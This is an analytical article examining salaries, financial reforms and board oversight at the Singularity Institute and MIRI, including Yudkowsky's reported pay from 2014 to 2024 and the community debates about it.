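Paul Crowley, another LessWrong commenter, thought Muehlhauser was being "unnecessarily defensive". Crowley supported SIAI's goals but could not have brought himself to take the pay cut its staff had taken. He thought SIAI should pay whatever it needed to recruit the people it wanted, with the normal discount for charitable work, as at an animal sanctuary. He regarded the talk of taxis as a rationalisation, because nobody could justify their spending on a life outside work in the same way.

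Crowley accepted that SIAI would be better off if Muehlhauser took less and stayed, but Muehlhauser would be worse off. People will take somewhat lower pay to do good, but few value the welfare of strangers enough to take vastly lower pay. If SIAI acted as though most would, it would lose staff worth far more to it than the savings. For the same reason, Crowley expected human employees to stay in the Bay Area, even though perfectly selfless machines would move to Honduras for the cheap rent.

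This is the best argument anyone made for SIAI's salaries. It treats the staff as ordinary employees and doesn't depend on how much an hour of anyone's work is worth to the distant future. SIAI could also test it in practice by seeing whether it could fill its jobs. The evidence was mixed. SIAI had found capable people at $36,000, but Muehlhauser said that the researchers he most wanted for work on decision theory and Friendly AI kept refusing, two of them in the previous three weeks. He attributed this partly to SIAI's past and present state, and didn't mention pay as a reason.

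Another reader cared less about the researchers' pay than about why SIAI was supporting them at all. SIAI gave them a freedom that universities reserve for people with proven achievements, and the reader hadn't yet seen work that justified this. Muehlhauser replied that some people liked his earlier papers and thought he was writing about the most important topic in the world. The reader apologised for sounding confrontational and accepted that the papers could be valuable as outreach, but still thought SIAI was giving unproven people the resources of top researchers.

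### Money or competence

SIAI's two leading figures disagreed in public about whether lack of money had been the problem. Yudkowsky commented that the recent reforms "would not and could not have happened" without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser answered that many of them had cost very little. When he became director and called SIAI's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things," he wrote, "it was a gap in general rationality." But he thought SIAI needed more money now that it was better run.

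Yudkowsky then explained, in a comment preserved with the original copy of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that he hadn't meant to blame everything on a lack of funds. He had known he couldn't run SIAI himself, and the people he hoped would run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences had not succeeded. Donations had kept SIAI going long enough to take a chance on hiring Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser later said that a conversation with Yudkowsky had raised his opinion of Yudkowsky's rationality, because several apparent blunders now seemed harder to have foreseen.

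The two accounts are compatible, but Yudkowsky's is not very reassuring for donors, because it means they had paid salaries for years while SIAI waited for someone who could manage it. John Maxwell, another commenter, said he would rather hear Yudkowsky thank donors for funding SIAI until it "stumbled across" employees who cared about good practice.

In his official reply on 12 June, Yudkowsky addressed tool AI, arguing that building a safe tool would need the same rare specialists as building a safe agent. Muehlhauser's official reply, on 10 July, covered the whole critique. He again conceded many of the points about past competence, but he thought reforming SIAI would be easier than starting again, because it had already gathered donors, attention and skilled people. If a more effective and equally flexible organisation appeared, he said, SIAI should probably close and try to send its supporters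 there.

Muehlhauser also blamed some of the remaining weaknesses on a lack of money. He said that it took a lot of resources to set out hundreds of arguments clearly, and that better management "costs money and is not exciting to donors". He quoted Yudkowsky as saying that SIAI existed to host experts on AI risk once it had enough funding to find and recruit them. On this view, SIAI's impact depended heavily on how many good people it could afford, which made salaries central to its plans even though Karnofsky had not complained about them.

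Karnofsky thanked them both and kept his position. He argued that the more broadly SIAI defined its mission, the more impressive its team had to be, because donors would have fewer specific results to judge it by. Muehlhauser had offered the Sequences, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and the Summit as achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. He also insisted on comparing SIAI with every charity that asks for donations, while he thought Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky wanted to compare it only with others working on the same risk.

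He did win one small point about money. His original post had advised donors who cared about human extinction to consider putting their gifts into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity until the donor recommends where to send it. He and Muehlhauser disagreed about whether the firms that run these accounts might refuse to send the money to a charity like SIAI. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed that they probably wouldn't refuse.

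## How did pay and financial oversight change afterwards?

SIAI had made most of its financial reforms before Karnofsky published his critique in May 2012. Muehlhauser described these reforms in his comments on the critique. Two of the most basic came in 2010, when the board began meeting monthly in February and SIAI began compiling monthly financial reports in December. Muehlhauser gave most of the credit to Amy Willey, whom SIAI had hired in December 2009, the month of the arrest over the theft. He said she had also helped to cancel many programs that cost more than they seemed to be worth.

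The other reforms came after September 2011, when Muehlhauser joined the staff. SIAI consolidated its bank accounts and had three or four people check them regularly. It began tracking the cost of each major project and sharing a summary with the board. Before that, as far as Muehlhauser knew, only Willey had done anything similar, for the 2011 Summit. SIAI also adopted a strategic plan, published monthly progress reports, and started following advice from its accountant that it had previously ignored.

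### What prompted the reforms

The monthly board meetings and financial reports came before the salary threads, which began in April 2011, so they can't have been a response to them. The later reforms came after the threads, and two of them resemble Reinhart's suggestions that SIAI itemise its program expenses and tell supporters what its researchers were doing. But Muehlhauser said he had read what experts recommended, consulted people who had solved the same problems, and done what they advised. He said that many of the reforms were in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. The effect of the theft is clearer, as Muehlhauser had heard that somebody at SIAI insisted on some monitoring of funds after it.

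Yudkowsky thought a lack of money had delayed the reforms, but Muehlhauser blamed a lack of competence. Muehlhauser said the strategic plan, progress reports, cost tracking and closer watch on the bank accounts had cost very little. Proper bookkeeping and better management cost more, but still less than some things SIAI had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. Muehlhauser's case is stronger on the financial controls, because although SIAI needed money to hire Willey and Muehlhauser, it didn't need much to have a second person read the bank statements.

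Other commenters were more forgiving. One had watched several charities, including the Wikimedia Foundation, take years to make changes that seemed obvious afterwards, and thought SIAI was normal in this respect. Another recalled that Anna Salamon had read beginners' guides to management while she ran the fellows program. She was trying to learn how to manage people and be productive, and hadn't thought to look for a guide to running a charity.

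### The $99,000 maximum

In September 2013, while denying that he had received a bonus for the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had never paid anyone more than $99,000 in a year. A former colleague suspected that this was right but had not checked.

The returns support the statement as far as they can be checked. The $95,550 for 2009 is below the limit even with the extra month's pay. For 2010 to 2013, ProPublica gives no individual figures, but it separates the pay of officers and key employees from all other salaries. The other salaries totaled $0 in 2010, $27,083 in 2011 and $80,257 in 2013, so nobody in that group can have earned $99,000 in those years. They totaled $188,729 in 2012, but in May of that year Muehlhauser said he believed everyone except Yudkowsky earned $48,000 or less.

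It remains unclear whether the statement was true of the officers, especially Yudkowsky. His entries in the returns for those four years would settle this. His reported pay for 2014 was $103,120, so the statement stopped being true soon after he made it.

### From $103,120 to $599,970

The table below shows Yudkowsky's reportable compensation, as published by ProPublica from IRS data. The third column adjusts the pay for inflation using the US consumer price index, and the last compares the unadjusted pay with MIRI's total spending.

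| Year | Reported pay | In 2024 dollars | MIRI's spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $103,120 | $137,000 | $947,787 | 10.9% |
| 2016 | $122,490 | $160,000 | $1,764,736 | 6.9% |
| 2018 | $125,000 | $156,000 | $3,660,550 | 3.4% |
| 2020 | $149,829 | $182,000 | $7,715,556 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $202,000 | $5,329,275 | 3.5% |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $590,000 | $6,882,810 | 8.3% |
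| 2024 | $599,970 | $599,970 | $6,508,701 | 9.2% |

Yudkowsky's corrected 2009 salary of $88,200 would be worth about $129,000 in 2024 dollars. By 2022 he was earning a little over one and a half times that amount. His pay then tripled in a single year, and by 2024 it was more than four and a half times his 2009 salary after adjusting for inflation. It was still a smaller share of spending than in 2009, when his salary equaled about 16% of SIAI's budget.

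At least one of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI earned more than he did in every year from 2018 to 2022, and five did in 2020. Edward Kmett, a programmer, received $599,902 in 2021, which was more than three and a half times Yudkowsky's pay that year and $68 less than Yudkowsky received in 2024.

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), the Form 990 for 2024, confirms the latest figure and lists $12,018 in other compensation. It gives no sign that the $599,970 included a one-off payment. Schedule J, which breaks down the pay of the best-paid staff, shows it as a single amount with no separate bonus, and MIRI left blank the space for explaining severance, pay linked to revenue and other irregular payments. The figure probably represents a full year at a $600,000 salary, because it is just $30 short of that amount and several colleagues' pay falls short of a round number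 by a similar amount.

The 2023 figure is harder to interpret. If Yudkowsky's salary had risen from its 2022 level to $600,000 about three weeks into January, he would have received roughly $573,000 that year. A smaller raise and a bonus could have produced the same total.

MIRI's spending is a better basis for comparison with Yudkowsky's 2024 pay than the contributions it received that year. He earned about $4,000 more than the $595,907 MIRI received in contributions, but by then MIRI was spending its savings, having taken in more than $33 million in contributions in 2020 and 2021.

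ProPublica shows MIRI's "executive compensation" rising from $1.3 million in 2023 to $3.1 million in 2024, apparently because MIRI reported many of the same people under a different heading. Other salaries fell by $1.6 million at the same time, and the two categories together rose by only about 4%.

### How the board sets pay

MIRI reported in its 2024 return that its board votes on the pay of officers and directors after discussing reports that include industry salary data. Anyone with a conflict of interest has to declare it and stay out of the discussion and the vote. Reinhart had found no account of such a process in SIAI's early returns.

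Yudkowsky chaired the board, so the rule on conflicts is important. Three of the board's five voting members were independent. MIRI paid nothing to Blake Borgeson, Edwin Evans or Anna Salamon, the former research fellow. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists Borgeson and Evans among the people who gave about $5,000 or more. As in 2011, some of the people overseeing Yudkowsky's pay were also donors.

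This process is close to what the law requires for an officer's pay to be presumed reasonable. But donors can't judge the result, because MIRI doesn't name the jobs or organisations in its salary data. The board might have compared Yudkowsky with researchers at AI companies, heads of other charities or successful authors, and the appropriate salary would be very different in each case. Outsiders can make their own comparison from public returns. In *Ryan Kidd's quick takes*, Kidd described collecting declared pay at many AI safety and effective altruism charities for 2019 to 2023, as part of a salary review at the research training program MATS. The returns omit most lower-paid staff, so an average from them would overstate ordinary salaries.

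MIRI also publishes audited accounts. *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists total assets of $16,493,789 for 2024, the same as the tax return, and the two documents' totals for 2023 differ by $40. An audit makes the figures more likely to be accurate, but auditors don't decide whether a salary is too high.

MIRI does not appear to have explained publicly why Yudkowsky's pay tripled. It gives no reason in its 2024 return, its December 2025 appeal for donations or its 2026 announcement of new gifts.

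### Reactions in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky's pay came up again on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good cost-effectively. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, had attacked Yudkowsky's arguments about AI, and one reader suspected that their business interests had influenced them. Another replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 and its president, Nate Soares, $235,000. This commenter argued that if the two men announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donors would stop giving and both would lose their jobs.

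A former MIRI intern defended the salaries by comparing them with pay elsewhere in AI. He said a researcher working on OpenAI's safety preparations started on $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offered senior researchers up to $450,000. He thought $600,000 was reasonable for somebody with twenty years' experience.

One commenter objected that such figures show what a person gives up only if that person could get one of those jobs, and that MIRI's salaries were very high by the standards of most quasi-academic research. LessWrong readers had a similar disagreement in 2011 over much smaller sums. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky could earn more as a writer and speaker than he did at MIRI. His book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller in 2025, which supports this view. But his pay had tripled two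 years earlier, when the board could not have known how well the book would sell.

The charge that money shaped Yudkowsky's opinions is weaker. He was warning about AI long before 2023, while earning far less. Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, also rejected the charge, saying that Yudkowsky could probably find another way to earn $600,000 with moderate effort. A high salary might still make it harder for someone to change his mind. Yudkowsky answered that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s, so he would probably keep his job if he did it again.

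One commenter believed that Yudkowsky's salary came from a donor's request that MIRI make him rich enough to say AI was safe, if he ever came to think so, without ruining himself. Yudkowsky corrected this, saying that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency for roughly that purpose, but not through MIRI. The commenter then added a note that the gift was separate from the salary.

Another participant said that if he shared Yudkowsky's views, he would spend nearly everything above Soares's pay on reducing the risk. V_V had made much the same argument years before. The reply was that giving the money away would be unfair to a donor who had meant Yudkowsky to keep it, but that applies only to the cryptocurrency. Nobody directly answered the point about the salary.

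One reader worried more about appearances than about Yudkowsky's motives. He thought that potential supporters of AI safety would see $600,000 as a lot of money, and that this would do more harm than Yudkowsky's financial independence did good. He thought it unwise to accept so much but was open to persuasion. His objection holds even if the salary is fair by industry standards, and it is hard to test.

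In a thread about the 2024 return, a harsher critic described MIRI as a "gravy train" for a small group of acquaintances who met occasionally to set their own pay. The board's stated procedure requires members with a conflict to leave the vote, which contradicts part of this claim, but a tax return can't show how independent-minded the other members are. The same critic thought Yudkowsky was earning about $120,000 when he wrote that he was on the "critical path". According to the returns, his pay was well below that at the time and didn't reach $120,000 until 2016.

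### Asking donors for more

In December 2025, MIRI appealed for $6 million in its first fundraiser for six years (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $5.4 million on people. It divided this among operations, outreach and research but didn't discuss individual salaries.

A reader asked for a concrete list of what MIRI had produced and spent over several years. An employee replied that MIRI published some of this information, but wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one exhaustively, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less. He also repeated a colleague's joke about being on a salary because wages are for people who can prove their worth "within a single hour". He acknowledged that a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though he thought it had been the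 right bet. His answer gave small donors little help in deciding what a researcher's work was worth.

The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI called this its strongest result ever. About 350 donors took part, more than half of them new. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Those two gifts together were about seven times what the fundraiser's individual donors had given, and the combined donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.
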